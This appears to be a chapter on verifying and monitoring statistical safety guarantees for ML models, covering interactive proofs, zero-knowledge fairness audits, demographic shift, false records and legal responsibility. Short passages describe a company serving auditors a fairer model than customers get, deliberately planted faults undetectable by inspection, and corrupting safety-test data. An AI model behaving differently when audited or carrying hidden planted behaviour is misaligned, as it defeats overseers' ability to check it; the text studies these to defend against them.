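The hospital can read the code or run it many times on invented data where the right answer is known. These checks find different errors. For example, test runs would probably not reveal that someone had given NDLR, the algorithm for fair linear regression, half the range it needs. In the résumé example, half of Hoeffding's margin is still about six times as wide as the t bound's, so violations would stay rare. Someone who read the formula would notice the mistake. A programming error that lets test records into training may be harder to spot in the code, but a flexible model would fit those records and break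 the limit far too often in test runs. Neither check shows that the company ran the same code on its own data.

Before training, the company could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the held-out data file, a short string that anyone with the file can recompute and that would change if the file did. The fingerprint shows that the company didn't swap the data later, but not that its engineers never looked at the data. The evidence is better if an outside body keeps the data until the final test.

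A stated δ is easy to check if the company also reports which bound it used, the number of test cases and the number of misses. Given 80 misses among 1,000 tumours, anyone can recompute the exact upper bound of 9.6%. The hospital cannot check a statement such as "safe with 95% confidence" in this way, because it doesn't include the information needed for the calculation.

*Science of Safe AI* calls for explicit assumptions, because systems can fail when their assumptions don't hold in practice. For the tumour network, the company should report where and when it collected the scans and how many came from each patient, so that an outsider could judge whether the cases were independent. The hospital needs its own data to find out whether its patients are similar to those in the company's scans.

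Unreported attempts leave the least evidence. If the company tries enough networks just over the 10% limit, one will probably pass by luck, and the report on it will look exactly like an honest one. The best protection is for the company to record every test before running it, for example in a public register.

The hospital can avoid most of these questions by testing the network on fresh cases, if it has the data. Such a test can't show whether the company could have supplied a better network, and it doesn't help a loan applicant who sees only one decision.

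### Is the model close to the best possible?

Shafer (2026), in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, gives the example of a seller who asks $1 million for a model with 80% accuracy. A buyer can confirm the 80% with a modest sample, but this doesn't show whether 80% is good, because the best model of the same kind might reach 81% or 99%.

Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, study how a buyer could find out with less data than it would take to train a model. The seller, or *prover*, proposes a model and exchanges messages with the buyer, or *verifier*, who can also draw random cases from the population. The verifier then either rejects or accepts a model h, which should satisfy

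L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε.

A model h is good enough if its error rate L(h) is at most L(H) + ε, where L(H) is the lowest error rate in a family of models H and ε is a tolerance. If the prover is honest, the verifier must accept a good enough model with probability at least 1 − δ. If the prover is dishonest, even if it has unlimited computing power, the verifier may accept a worse model with probability at most δ. Rejection is similar to No Solution Found (NSF), except that a verifier who always rejected would fail the requirement for honest provers.

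Cryptographers could already prove that a company had carried out a computation correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this isn't enough, because correct training can produce a bad model whether the data is skewed or good.

A seller can prove that no other model in a family is much better than its own by showing that every model in the family has at least a certain error rate. In the simplest family, a model classifies a tumour as malignant if one measurement is above a cutoff. Suppose that 10% of all tumours are malignant with a measurement below 3, and another 10% are benign with a measurement above 5. Any cutoff below 3 misclassifies all of those benign tumours, and any cutoff of 3 or more misclassifies all of those malignant ones, so every cutoff has an error rate of at least 10%. The seller names the two groups, and the buyer can check their sizes with a small sample. If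 the seller's cutoff has an error rate of 12%, the buyer knows that no other cutoff is more than 2 percentage points better. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a *certificate of loss*.

They extend the idea to a family in which each model combines d cutoffs. Learning such a model takes a number of cases roughly proportional to d. The certificate now lists d pairs of groups, but the buyer only has to test whether its cases look like a sample from the distribution the seller described, rather than measure each pair. The test takes about √d cases, ignoring logarithmic factors.

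A small sample is enough because pairs of cases from the same group are much more common when the cases come from fewer groups. If a seller claims that cases are spread evenly over 10,000 groups, a sample of 300 should contain four or five such pairs. If the cases actually came from only 1,000 of the groups, the sample would contain about 45.

In return, the buyer accepts a weaker guarantee, because the accepted model's error rate may be up to twice the lowest possible rate, plus ε. Mutreja and Shafer (2022), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, removed the factor of two for a family whose models pick out d intervals on a line. Their buyer also needs about √d cases, but reducing ε raises that number faster than it raises the number needed for learning. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.02, checking takes about a fourteenth as much data as learning, ignoring constants, rather than a hundredth,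 which is the ratio of √d to d. The seller's data requirement grows with d², because the seller has to describe the population as well as train a model.

Mutreja and Shafer also proved that the buyer needs at least about √d cases for any family of models. Here d is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases that models in the family can label in every possible way. The saving is therefore at most quadratic.

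For some families of models, verification takes almost as much data as learning. Goldwasser and colleagues construct a family with about d² possible inputs, in which every model labels half of the inputs benign and half malignant. If every real case is malignant, each model is wrong on half of the inputs, and the best model is the one whose mistakes fall on the rarest inputs. To judge a model, the buyer has to find out which inputs are rare, and nothing the seller sends can reduce that work. The buyer needs at least about d cases, roughly as many as learning takes.

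A buyer can sometimes use a simpler kind of data instead of less data. In another of their protocols, the seller can look up the correct answer for any input, while the buyer has only random cases. The buyer asks the seller many questions and hides among them some it can already answer, so it will probably catch a seller who lies. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) improves this protocol so that the buyer's sample doesn't grow with the length of the inputs. It also shows that a constant number of labelled examples is enough for any family if a fixed rule determines every label and even the honest seller has unlimited computing power. No real seller has that power, so a protocol is useful only if an honest seller can feasibly do the work.

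The hospital can check a fixed limit such as 10% with an ordinary sample, so it doesn't need any of this. A certificate of loss might be more useful after an NSF result, because it could prove that no model in the family meets the limit. But the certificates described here cover simple families and ordinary error rates, and a neural network is far more complicated.

### A certificate that any user can check

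In an interactive proof, the provider has to answer each user's questions. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) proposes that the provider instead publish one certificate with the model, which any user can later check using their own data.

The method applies to algorithms that learn by querying averages over the population, such as the average change in error when one weight increases slightly. Each query can depend on earlier answers, so reusing the same data carries the same risk as reusing a test set. With the best methods, the amount of data needed to answer k such queries grows with √k.

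In the simplest version, the certificate is the list of answers the company used. A user reruns the algorithm with those answers, which reveals all k questions, and then checks every answer against their own data. The user's data can't have influenced the questions, so the amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of k, as when a user tests k existing models on the same cases.

A model that passes is, with high probability, valid for the user's own population, even if the company trained it on a different one or cheated. But Ngo and Kim guarantee that an honest certificate will pass only for the case where the two populations are the same. A hospital with unusual patients might therefore reject a network that would work well there.

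With the certificate, a user needs less data but must still repeat a calculation about as long as the original. Few users could do this for a large neural network. The provider also has to reveal the model and the answers that guided its training. For algorithms that use random numbers, the result covers only those with a small, fixed number of random stages, and it relies on an idealised model of cryptographic hashing.

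Ngo and Kim also prove a limit on their approach. For a large class of protocols, the number of cases needed to check k questions grows only logarithmically with k. But proving that a model is close to the best in its family takes at least about √d cases, so the number of questions must grow exponentially with √d. With d = 10,000, that is about 2¹⁰⁰ questions, ignoring constants, which is too many for any computer.

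### Proving fairness without revealing the model

Companies often want to keep their models secret, and their training data may be private. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a company prove a statement about secret data without revealing anything else about the data. The company first publishes a *commitment*, a string that fixes the secret without disclosing it. If the company later changes the model, the proof no longer matches the commitment.

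Three systems apply this to different stages of a model's life.

*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) describes Confidential-PROFITT as a way to prove that a company trained a decision tree or random forest with a particular fairness algorithm, and reports a time of 0.0005 seconds, averaged over many uses. But a dishonest company could choose training data on which the model looks fair, or use another model after certification. To rule out a switch of models, the company would have to add a proof to every answer.

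In *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), a company gives each customer a certificate about their own decision. The company commits to the network's weights. It then proves that the decision would stay the same for any value of the sensitive characteristics, such as race, and for any change in the other inputs up to a distance r. The certificate states r, or a lower bound on it that takes less computation to prove.

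If a network ignores race completely, the certificate's r is just the applicant's distance from the boundary between approval and refusal. An applicant close to that boundary gets a small r even though the network didn't discriminate. The certificate also doesn't cover training or compare error rates between groups.

Yadav and colleagues report that producing a certificate on a German credit data set took 1.17 minutes on average, and that the certificate was 43.5 KB. Franzese and colleagues report a time of almost four minutes per customer for a network with only 130 parameters.

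**Service to customers.** OATH follows the model into use and works in three phases:

1. The company commits to its model and to a set of calibration data. It proves that, on those data, the difference between two groups' rates of positive decisions is below a public limit.
2. A customer sends a signed query and receives a signed answer. The customer also sends the auditor a fingerprint of both, which reveals neither.
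3. The company proves that the difference is below the limit for all the queries it answered. The auditor then picks random queries from each group, and the company proves that the committed model produced those answers and that the records match the customers' fingerprints.

The last phase is a defence against both kinds of cheating. If the company chose unusually easy calibration data, the difference will show up among real customers. If it switched models, some of the sampled answers will probably be wrong. When cheating changes the measured difference by ε and the auditor checks ν queries per group, the probability of catching it is at least

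1 − (1 − ε/2)^ν.

With 3,800 queries per group, a company that hides one percentage point has about a 5 in a billion chance of escaping detection. If it hides a quarter of a point, the chance is under 1%. The number of queries needed doesn't depend on how many customers the company serves.

For a simple logistic regression on a laptop, the first phase took between 10 and 157 seconds. Each customer's query took about a quarter of a second, and the audit took about 83 minutes. Franzese and colleagues estimate that auditing a network with 42.5 million parameters would take 9.7 seconds per customer query, averaged over all queries. But they say that one proof for such a network takes about nine minutes, so 7,600 proofs would take about 47 days if run one after another on a single machine.

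*FairZK* (2025) measures fairness from a model's parameters and some aggregated information about the inputs, so it doesn't need proofs about individual answers. It produced a proof for a model with 47 million parameters in only 343 seconds. But someone still has to establish that the aggregated information describes the people who will use the service.

OATH also depends on facts that its proof doesn't establish. Franzese and colleagues assume that customers are real and describe themselves truthfully, and that the company, its customers and the auditor don't collude. Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants in each of two groups, and approves 50% of group A and 30% of group B. If it could invent 4,000 applicants in group B and approve them all, the measured difference in approval rates would fall from 20 points to zero.

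Checking a limit on missed tumours would also require patients' confirmed diagnoses, which aren't in the scans or the network's answers. Someone would have to supply them later, and a zero-knowledge proof can't show that they are correct.

### Can a company behave well only during an audit?

In a *black-box* audit, the auditor sends inputs to the model and reads its answers. Franzese and colleagues argue that such audits don't reliably measure the risk of unfairness. A company that recognises the auditor's queries can answer them with a fairer model than the one its customers get. Even if the auditor finds a problem, the company can dismiss it as an overlooked bug.

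A similar problem arises if the company knows the test data in advance, because it can adjust its model to them. *Fairness in the Eyes of the Data* (Segal, Adi and colleagues, 2020) studies an interactive fairness test, both when only the tester holds the test data and when the model's creator knows them beforehand. It also uses cryptography to let the tester query the model without either side revealing its sensitive data.

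Yadav and colleagues add that conventional audits depend on a reference data set and a trusted third party, may leak details of the model, and can't guarantee that every customer gets the same model. A better audit would sample answers that real customers have already received. If a company has committed to one model but secretly uses another that changes 2% of the answers, then by the 3/n rule, comparing about 150 random answers with those of the committed model would probably expose the switch.

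In a *white-box* audit, the company gives the auditor the model and its training data. The auditor can then repeat the safety test and read the code. But companies are reluctant to reveal trade secrets, and privacy law may prevent them from sharing records such as medical data. Franzese and colleagues note that forged data and switched models are hard to detect even with this access.

Theory also shows that some deliberately planted faults can't be found by inspecting a finished model, even with full access to it. Random testing may miss such a fault too, if it appears only on very rare inputs. The network could then meet its 10% limit on average and still contain planted behaviour that the hospital would never accept. An auditor who suspects this has to investigate who trained the network and who could have altered the data.

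### Which check suits whom?

| Check | Main cost | What the company reveals | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on fresh cases | Labelled data | The model's answers | Customers with their own data |
| Interactive proof | Some data, and the company's time for each buyer | The model and facts about the population | Buyers of a few simple kinds of model |
| Published certificate | Some data, and about as much computing as the original run | The model and the answers used in training | Users with enough computing power |
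| FairProof | Over a minute per decision | The decision and its certificate | The person affected |
| OATH | Little per customer, but a long audit for large models | Group sizes and whether the limit is met | An auditor, with customers' help |
| Black-box audit | Test data and an auditor's time | The model's answers | An auditor with access to the service |
| White-box audit | Expert time and access to private data | The model, code and data | An auditor the company or the law admits |

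The hospital should start with a fresh test if it can collect enough diagnosed cases. A fresh test also protects the hospital against unreported retries, because a network that passed the company's test by luck has no advantage on new patients. A loan applicant can't run such a test and needs either a personal certificate or an auditor who checks the lender's answers to many people. The personal certificate can't show whether the lender refuses one group more often than another, so an applicant worried about that needs the auditor.

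## What makes a guarantee fail after deployment?

The hospital's fresh test and the company's safety test both rely on the assumption that tested and future cases are independent draws from one population. Eighty misses among 1,000 malignant tumours support a bound of 9.6% only for tumours from the same population as those 1,000. A network can therefore pass a valid test this year and exceed its 10% limit next year without anyone making a mistake. The population may change on its own or because of the model. Some of the records may be false. The chance of at least one failure also grows when people run the algorithm repeatedly, even if the risk in each run is small.

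### A different mix of patients

Suppose the tumour network is more likely to miss tumours in younger patients. In the test data, 200 of the 1,000 malignant tumours are in patients under 50. The network misses 34 of those and 40 of the other 800, for a total of 74 misses, ten fewer than the exact binomial test allows. Two years later, a new screening programme has raised the younger patients' share of malignant tumours to half.

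| Patients | Miss rate | Share in the test data | Share two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and over | 5% | 80% | 50% |
| Under 50 | 17% | 20% | 50% |
| All | | 7.4% missed | 11% missed |

The network and the tumours within each age group are unchanged. The network breaks its limit only because more of the patients are now younger, and it performs worse on them. It would break the limit whenever younger patients made up more than 42% of the total.

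If the hospital knows the new shares in advance, it can correct for them before it approves the network. It weights each record by its group's new share divided by the group's old share, which is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for younger patients and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for the rest. The estimate becomes (34 × 2.5 + 40 × 0.625)/1,000, or 11%, and the network fails the test.

*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere et al., 2022) introduces Shifty, a Seldonian algorithm that includes this correction. The user names the characteristic whose shares may change and gives either the new shares or a range for each. If the user gives ranges, the algorithm computes its bound for the worst mix they allow. Using the t bound, the hospital could approve this network for any share of younger patients up to about 28%. Between 28% and 42%, the network would still meet the limit, but 1,000 tumours are too few to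 show it.

Shifty assumes that the groups' shares change but nothing within each group does, so it is useful for a limit on an overall rate, such as the hospital's. It doesn't help the employer in the résumé example if the only change is that more applicants come from group A, because the gap d compares averages within each group. But if the records also gave applicants' ages, a change in the mix of ages within A could change the gap, and Shifty could allow for that.

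The user also has to forecast the shares. A hospital can probably forecast next year's from its bookings, but it would have to guess for a network it plans to keep for ten years. A wider range is safer, but it makes the algorithm return No Solution Found (NSF) more often.

### How well has Shifty worked?

Giguere and colleagues reported that Shifty's models stayed fair after a demographic shift, while those from existing methods did not, in tests on records of university entrance exams and later grades. Buchner, Schutte and colleagues reran the experiments with the original code for *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*. Their paper summarises a second claim by Giguere and colleagues, that the guarantee does not reduce performance when there is enough training data.

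That second claim has held up less well in comparisons by other researchers. *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (2023) gave Shifty the exact new distribution, which is more information than a real user would have. Shifty's models were fairer than the baseline's, and on COMPAS, a set of criminal-justice records, they were about 65% accurate. The paper's own method, which corrects the training data and then trains a new model, was fairer still, with similar or higher accuracy. The paper attributes the difference to Shifty choosing among models already trained on the old data. A designer could fix this weakness in the search without changing the safety test.

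*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) reports much worse figures. Shifty's accuracy was close to 50% on COMPAS, and on a set of income records it was up to 30 points lower than a model trained for accuracy alone. Shifty also lost a lot of accuracy when researchers trained models on data from 80,000 Californians and applied them to people in other states.

Both papers were promoting a rival method. The difference between 65% and 50% on COMPAS also suggests that the result depends heavily on the limit and on how much change Shifty has to allow for. Moving from California to another state probably changes wages and jobs within each group, so Shifty's assumption fails there and its guarantee no longer holds.

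### Changes within a group

Reweighting fails when the new cases differ from all the old ones. If the hospital buys a new scanner, no weighting of the old images can show how the network will perform on images from the new scanner.

Fairness guarantees can fail this way too, because the employer's gap depends on how far apart the groups' average aptitudes are. A line with slope 0.96 has a gap of 0.08 when the averages differ by 2, which is within the limit of 0.1. If the difference later grows to 3, the gap becomes 0.12, which exceeds the limit.

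One precaution is to certify the model at a stricter limit than the deployer needs. Say the hospital has shown that its network misses at most 6% of malignant tumours, and a fraction q of future tumours comes from a source it knows nothing about. In the worst case the network misses all of those, so its miss rate is at most

6% × (1 − q) + q.

This stays under 10% as long as q is below about 4%. That margin is enough for a few transfers from another hospital, but not for a new scanner.

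Another approach is to model the change. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) mentions a 2020 method that extends the framework to environments that change over time while keeping the usual candidate search and safety test. Any such method must assume some link between the past and the future, for example that conditions change gradually. This is plausible for an ageing population, but a new scanner changes the images suddenly, so the hospital has to collect new ones and test again.

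### When the model changes people's lives

A deployed model can alter the population it was tested on. For example, once applicants learn what the employer's model scores highly, they will write their résumés to match, and the relation between résumé score and aptitude may no longer hold.

An agent that switches to a new policy can calculate exactly how its own actions will differ, and Prinster and colleagues use this to correct their calibration. But they assume that the environment stays the same, which is false if people respond to the new policy.

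Decisions can also harm people later in ways that no test of the predictions would reveal. A bank might equalise its approval rates by lending to more people in a poorer group. If many of them can't repay, they end up worse off than if the bank had refused them. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents ELF, a Seldonian algorithm that applies its constraint to this later effect. Earlier methods required a formula for how predictions affect people's lives, whereas ELF requires records of each person's details, the old model's prediction and a later measure of how the person fared, such as their savings rate two years after the decision.

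The constraint function for a group A is

g(θ) = τ − E[I | A],

where I is the later measure under the new model and τ is the lowest acceptable average. The bank could set τ to the average that group A reached under the old model. The records show only what followed the old model's decisions, so ELF reweights them by importance sampling, as the insulin example did for doses. The rest is the usual split into a candidate search and a safety test.

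As with insulin doses, this works only if the old model sometimes made each decision for each kind of applicant. Weber and colleagues note that many classifiers already assign some probability to every answer. But the bank also has to act on those probabilities, which means making some loan decisions at random. A bank that refuses everyone below a fixed cutoff has no records of how those people would have fared with a loan.

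Weber and colleagues tested ELF on records of young people leaving foster care in the United States. The classifier predicted who would get a full-time job, and the constraints required that its later impact be at least as good as the old model's for both White and Black youth, each with δ = 0.1. In 500 trials, ELF never returned a model that violated either constraint. It returned no model with fewer than 1,000 records, and returned one 91% of the time with 4,096. The alternatives, which included ordinary logistic regression and three methods that enforce other definitions of fairness, never satisfied both constraints. With 1,000 records, their accuracy was over 90%, compared with 83% for ELF, and the difference shrank as the data grew.

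Weber and colleagues used data from real people in this experiment but generated the later impact from a formula. A person's impact is the prediction (1 for a job, 0 for none) times a weight, plus random noise that depends on race, so a new model does at least as well as the old one for a group exactly when it predicts a job for at least as large a share of that group. A model that predicts a job for everyone would satisfy both limits, and the researchers added a requirement of at least 75% accuracy. The experiment shows that ELF can learn a simple relation from data without being given it, but not that real effects on savings or health are strong or steady enough to detect. When the researchers weakened the link between prediction and impact, ELF returned models less often.

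The guarantee also requires that a decision affects people in the same way whichever model made it. This could fail if a bank greatly increased its lending in one town, because prices and wages there might change for everyone. Weber and colleagues concede that ELF also assumes the world hasn't changed since the data was collected, which may be unreasonable when the impact takes years to appear. A bank that measures savings two years after each loan would have to base its new model on loans at least two years old, then wait two more years to see whether the model had worked.

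### False records

The proof of the safety test also assumes that the records are correct. *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Ozisik and Thomas, 2020) examines how many false records it takes before the test approves a decision policy that is worse than the current one. It considers the worst case, in which someone who knows everything about the test deliberately corrupts the data. In an insulin simulation and a small maze, each with 1,500 genuine records, one version of the test failed after a single false record and another after 49, about 3% of the total.

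Accidental errors will seldom do as much damage as deliberate ones, because they are not aimed at the test. But Ozisik and Thomas point out that such errors are common where data come from handwritten doctors' notes or faulty devices, and that a wrongly configured insulin pump could produce 49 records in one morning.

An algorithm called *Panacea* defends against false records by capping how much any one record can count. If each of n records adds at most c to the total, k false ones can raise the average by at most about kc/n. With 1,500 records, a cap of 3 and 10 false records, that is 0.02. The user states the largest number of false records to expect and how far they may raise the confidence bound, and the algorithm calculates the cap. In the insulin simulation, the version that had failed after one false record withstood 64 with *Panacea*.

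The cap that protects against false records also reduces the credit a good policy gets from genuine ones, so the algorithm keeps the old policy more often. The protection disappears if the user sets the permitted rise too high, and the user has to guess the number of false records. Ozisik and Thomas suggest basing this guess on the known error rates of the software that prepared the data.

A simple error rate is much less fragile, because each tumour counts once. If the hospital thinks up to 10 of its 1,000 diagnoses or network outputs might be wrong, it can lower the number of misses it allows from 84 to 74. False records in the data used to choose the candidate can produce a bad candidate, but the safety test should still catch it. No later test makes up for false records in the safety test's own data, so a deployer with limited time should check those records first.

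### Small risks add up

A guarantee can fail even when nothing is wrong with the data, because δ permits some failures. If 20 independent runs each have a 5% chance of returning a model that breaks the limit, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. This is a maximum, and if the true failure rate were 1%, which is compatible with the larger experiments described earlier, the chance would be 18%.

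Whether the 64% matters depends on whose risk it is. If 20 hospitals each train a network on their own patients, each hospital still has a 5% risk of a bad network, and on average at most one of them will have one. A company that supplies all 20 should expect a complaint sooner or later. A hospital that retrains every year for 20 years will have at most one bad year on average. That may be tolerable if the harm from missed tumours adds up year by year, but not if a single bad year would be a disaster.

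Users may overlook that the evidence supporting an old network doesn't carry over to a retrained one. A network that has worked well for a year has a year of confirmed diagnoses to support it, while its replacement has only passed one test. If nothing suggests that the population has changed, keeping the old network may be safer.

Retrying after an algorithm returns "No Solution Found" (NSF) is riskier than retraining every year because the retries reuse the same safety data. As a result, if each try has a 5% risk of failure, the risk of at least one failure over 20 tries can reach 20 × 5%, or 100%.

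The standard remedy is to divide δ among the runs. By Boole's inequality, 20 runs at δ = 0.0025 have a total risk of at most 5%, whether or not the runs are independent. The hospital could then accept at most 73 misses in 1,000 tumours, instead of 84. To keep the same margin, it would need about twice as much data with Hoeffding's inequality, or 2.9 times as much with the t bound.

A hospital that doesn't know how often it will retrain can give run number k a risk of

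δ / (k(k + 1)).

These shares never add up to more than δ, however many runs there are. The first run gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the twentieth 0.012%. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the twentieth test needs about three times as much data as a single test at 5%.

A user who has studied the misses needs new safety data, no matter how small δ is, as with any reused test set. The user can still add the old safety data to the data for choosing the next candidate.

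### Watching the model in use

These precautions don't cover unexpected changes, so the deployer has to keep checking. An ordinary test is unsuitable because repeating it indefinitely will almost certainly produce a false alarm, even for a network exactly at its limit.

Some tests remain valid at every moment. One of the simplest works like a bet against the network. The hospital starts with a score of 1. Each time the network misses a malignant tumour, the hospital multiplies the score by 1.5, and each time the network detects one, by 0.944. These numbers compare how likely each result is at a miss rate of 15% with how likely it is at 10%:

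0.15/0.10 = 1.5 and 0.85/0.90 = 0.944.

If the miss rate is 10% or less, the score doesn't grow on average, since 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.944 = 1. The chance that the score *ever* reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, by an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939. So the hospital can check the score after every tumour, for as long as it likes, and sound the alarm at 20, with a total false-alarm risk of at most 5%.

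Real changes take time to detect. The score reaches 20 after about 85 malignant tumours if the miss rate rises to 20%, and after about 250 if it rises to 15%. If it rises only to 12%, this version may never detect the change. A version designed for 12% would need about 1,400 malignant tumours, or 14,000 tumours in all if one in ten is malignant.

A long good record makes the test slower to detect a rise in the miss rate. After 500 malignant tumours at a miss rate of 8%, the score is typically about 0.00004. If a new scanner then raises the miss rate to 15%, the alarm comes after roughly 1,070 more tumours instead of 250. The hospital can avoid this delay by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. This removes the lifetime limit on false alarms, but still controls how often they occur on average. If the alarm is set at a score of 1,000 instead of 20, at least 1,000 malignant tumours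 will pass on average before a false alarm, and a rise to 15% will be detected in under 600 tumours.

The test requires only that the chance of a miss, given everything seen so far, stays within the limit, so cases can come from different populations. This suits a hospital whose mix of patients varies. The condition is harder to meet for a language-model agent, because one mistake can make the next more likely. Such an agent might fail rarely on average and still have stretches in which its risk is high. Bensalem and colleagues list two related problems as unsolved for these agents: how to estimate bounds from logs whose entries depend on each other, and how to weaken a guarantee gradually as conditions drift.

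Recent work also checks agents while they run. The guarantee in one system, Agent Behavioral Contracts, covers a window of a set number of steps and includes a probability and a confidence level. The system found 5.2 to 6.8 minor violations per session that went unnoticed without it.

One of the three checks they propose themselves compares the agent's surroundings with the conditions it was certified for, and needs no record of harm. If the surroundings don't meet those conditions, the system restricts the plan or hands over to a person. In their example, a robot in a care home may use a dim corridor only at reduced speed, and may not enter a room during a clinical procedure.

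A hospital can similarly monitor its patients' ages, which it knows long before it has enough confirmed diagnoses to estimate a miss rate. A rising share of younger patients is an early warning, but an imperfect one, because the calculation above depends on younger patients' share of malignant tumours, not of all patients. Monitoring ages also would not detect the effects of a new scanner.

### What the deployer has to do

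Monitoring returns to the deployer some of the work the algorithm had taken over, and the most expensive part is finding out what really happened. A missed tumour is one the network called benign, so a hospital that biopsies only the tumours the network flagged will never see a miss, and the score will fall steadily however bad the network is. The hospital also has to follow up a random sample of the tumours called benign. A bank has a harder problem, since it can't observe whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could lend to a few of them at random, but it would have to accept the losses.

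The deployer also has to decide in advance what to do when the alarm goes off. At a miss rate of 15%, the hospital's network will have missed about 37 tumours by the time the score reaches 20, about 12 more than the limit allows, and every week of discussion adds to that number. NSF is harmless before deployment because the old system is still running. After two years with the network, the doctors may be out of practice and the old software may be gone, so the hospital needs to keep its fallback working.

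## Who is responsible for a model that came with a guarantee?

Thomas and colleagues write that their framework shifts a burden from the user to the designer. They mean the burden of checking. Blame and legal liability do not have to move with it. If a driver pays a garage to inspect the brakes, the garage does the checking, but the driver is still to blame for ignoring a warning light. In many countries, the maker of a defective product is liable for injuries it causes even if nobody was careless, so the carmaker may have to pay if a faulty brake injures someone.

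In the UMass Amherst press release, Thomas calls the framework "a tool for the machine learning researcher" and claims only that it leads to algorithms people can more easily use responsibly.

### Who could have prevented the failure?

Blame should normally fall on whoever could reasonably have prevented the harm but did not. For a model with a guarantee, who that is depends on what went wrong.

| What went wrong | Who could most easily have prevented it | What can change the answer |
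|---|---|---|
| The constraint measured the wrong thing | User | The designer supplied the constraint ready-made |
| An assumption behind the bound was false | Designer | The designer stated it clearly and the user ignored it |
| The code contained an error | Designer | The user had altered the code |
| The data did not represent the people affected | User | The deployer used the model on people it was not meant for |
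| The sample was unlucky, within δ | Nobody | Someone chose δ carelessly or hid failed attempts |
| The model went into use despite "No Solution Found" (NSF) | Deployer | The user did not pass the result on |

Some of these answers are open to dispute. A doctor knows more about low blood sugar than a programmer does, so it seems fair to hold the doctor responsible for choosing the measure. But a hiring manager who picks a constraint from the designer's menu relies on the designer's judgement. The more a designer advertises a tool to beginners, the harder it is to blame a beginner for choosing badly from its menu.

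Stating an assumption does not always shift responsibility from the designer to the user. A statistician who reads "assumes normally distributed averages" knows to worry about rare events, but a ward manager probably doesn't. The designer could protect the ward manager better by preventing the software from running when the data contain too few events.

The hardest case is when the guarantee fails by bad luck, which can happen with probability up to δ. One view is that nobody is to blame, as when a properly tested drug has a known side effect. The opposing view is that the user chose δ on behalf of the people harmed, and could have lowered it by collecting more data. On that view, the fault lies in the choice of δ, and is the same whether or not the sample turns out to be unlucky. A company that accepts a 5% risk for a million patients to save a month of testing has acted badly even if its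 model turns out to be fine.

Ignoring an NSF result looks like a clear mistake by the deployer. The deployer may be right to use the rejected model if it is still the best choice available, but has to justify that choice without the guarantee.

### Does anyone remain to blame?

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argued that nobody is responsible for the behaviour of some machines. The argument is that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it. The makers and operators of a machine that learns from experience may no longer be able to, so it would be unjust to hold them responsible. The paper concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which it considers unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* restates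 the argument as a matter of degree: the less people can control a technology or intervene in it, the less others can reasonably hold them responsible for it.

A guarantee weakens this argument for the behaviour it covers. A hospital may not be able to predict which patient a dosing model will harm, but if it accepted a limit of 2% and a δ of 0.05, it can't claim that harm to some patients was unforeseeable. People are often responsible for risks they can predict only in aggregate, such as the number of accidents on a road they designed. The guarantee doesn't cover harms that nobody thought to limit, so a gap in responsibility could remain there, though someone might still be at fault for not looking for those harms.

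An injured patient may want an explanation and compensation even when blame would be unfair, and somebody has to prevent the next injury. A hospital can owe all three without having done anything wrong.

In practice, people may find someone to blame too easily. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) studied well-known accidents involving automated systems and the news coverage of them. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) gives airline pilots as an example. Software controls almost everything a modern aircraft does for most of a flight, but US regulations make the pilots responsible for the aircraft's operation, and courts have consistently upheld this.

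For a dosing model, the nearest human is the nurse who gives the injection. A certificate could make things worse for the nurse, because investigators may assume that a certified model was right and look for a human error. It could also help if the vendor's own test shows that 60 of 4,000 patients had a severe low, because the nurse can then point out that such events happen even when everyone follows the instructions.

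### An algorithm that nobody could call negligent

Thomas and colleagues mention but do not pursue a weaker promise, explicitly about blame, under which an algorithm rejects a model only if the data show that it breaks the limit.

Suppose the limit is that at most 2% of patients have a severe low, and both rules use exact binomial tests at 95% confidence.

| Patients tested | Severe lows a Seldonian test allows | Severe lows the weaker rule allows |
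|---|---|---|
| 10 | Cannot pass | 1 (10%) |
| 100 | Cannot pass | 5 (5%) |
| 4,000 | 65 (1.6%) | 95 (2.4%) |

With less data, the Seldonian test becomes stricter, while the weaker rule becomes more lenient. Under the weaker rule, a company that wanted protection from lawsuits would do best to test on as few patients as possible.

The protection probably wouldn't last in court anyway. Negligence generally means taking less care than a reasonable person would, and a reasonable seller of insulin software would test it on more than ten patients. An injured patient could argue that the company should have collected more data, and could also use records from after the model went into service. Passing a Seldonian test is much better evidence of care, because it shows that the company looked for the harm and had enough data to find it, though only for the harm that the company chose to measure.

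### European law

The EU's AI Act places most duties on the *provider*, which develops an AI system or has one developed and supplies it under its own name, and on the *deployer*, which uses it. As of October 2026, the main duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July and now in force, postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. A hiring model would normally belong to the first group, and a dosing model that needs outside approval as a medical device to the second.

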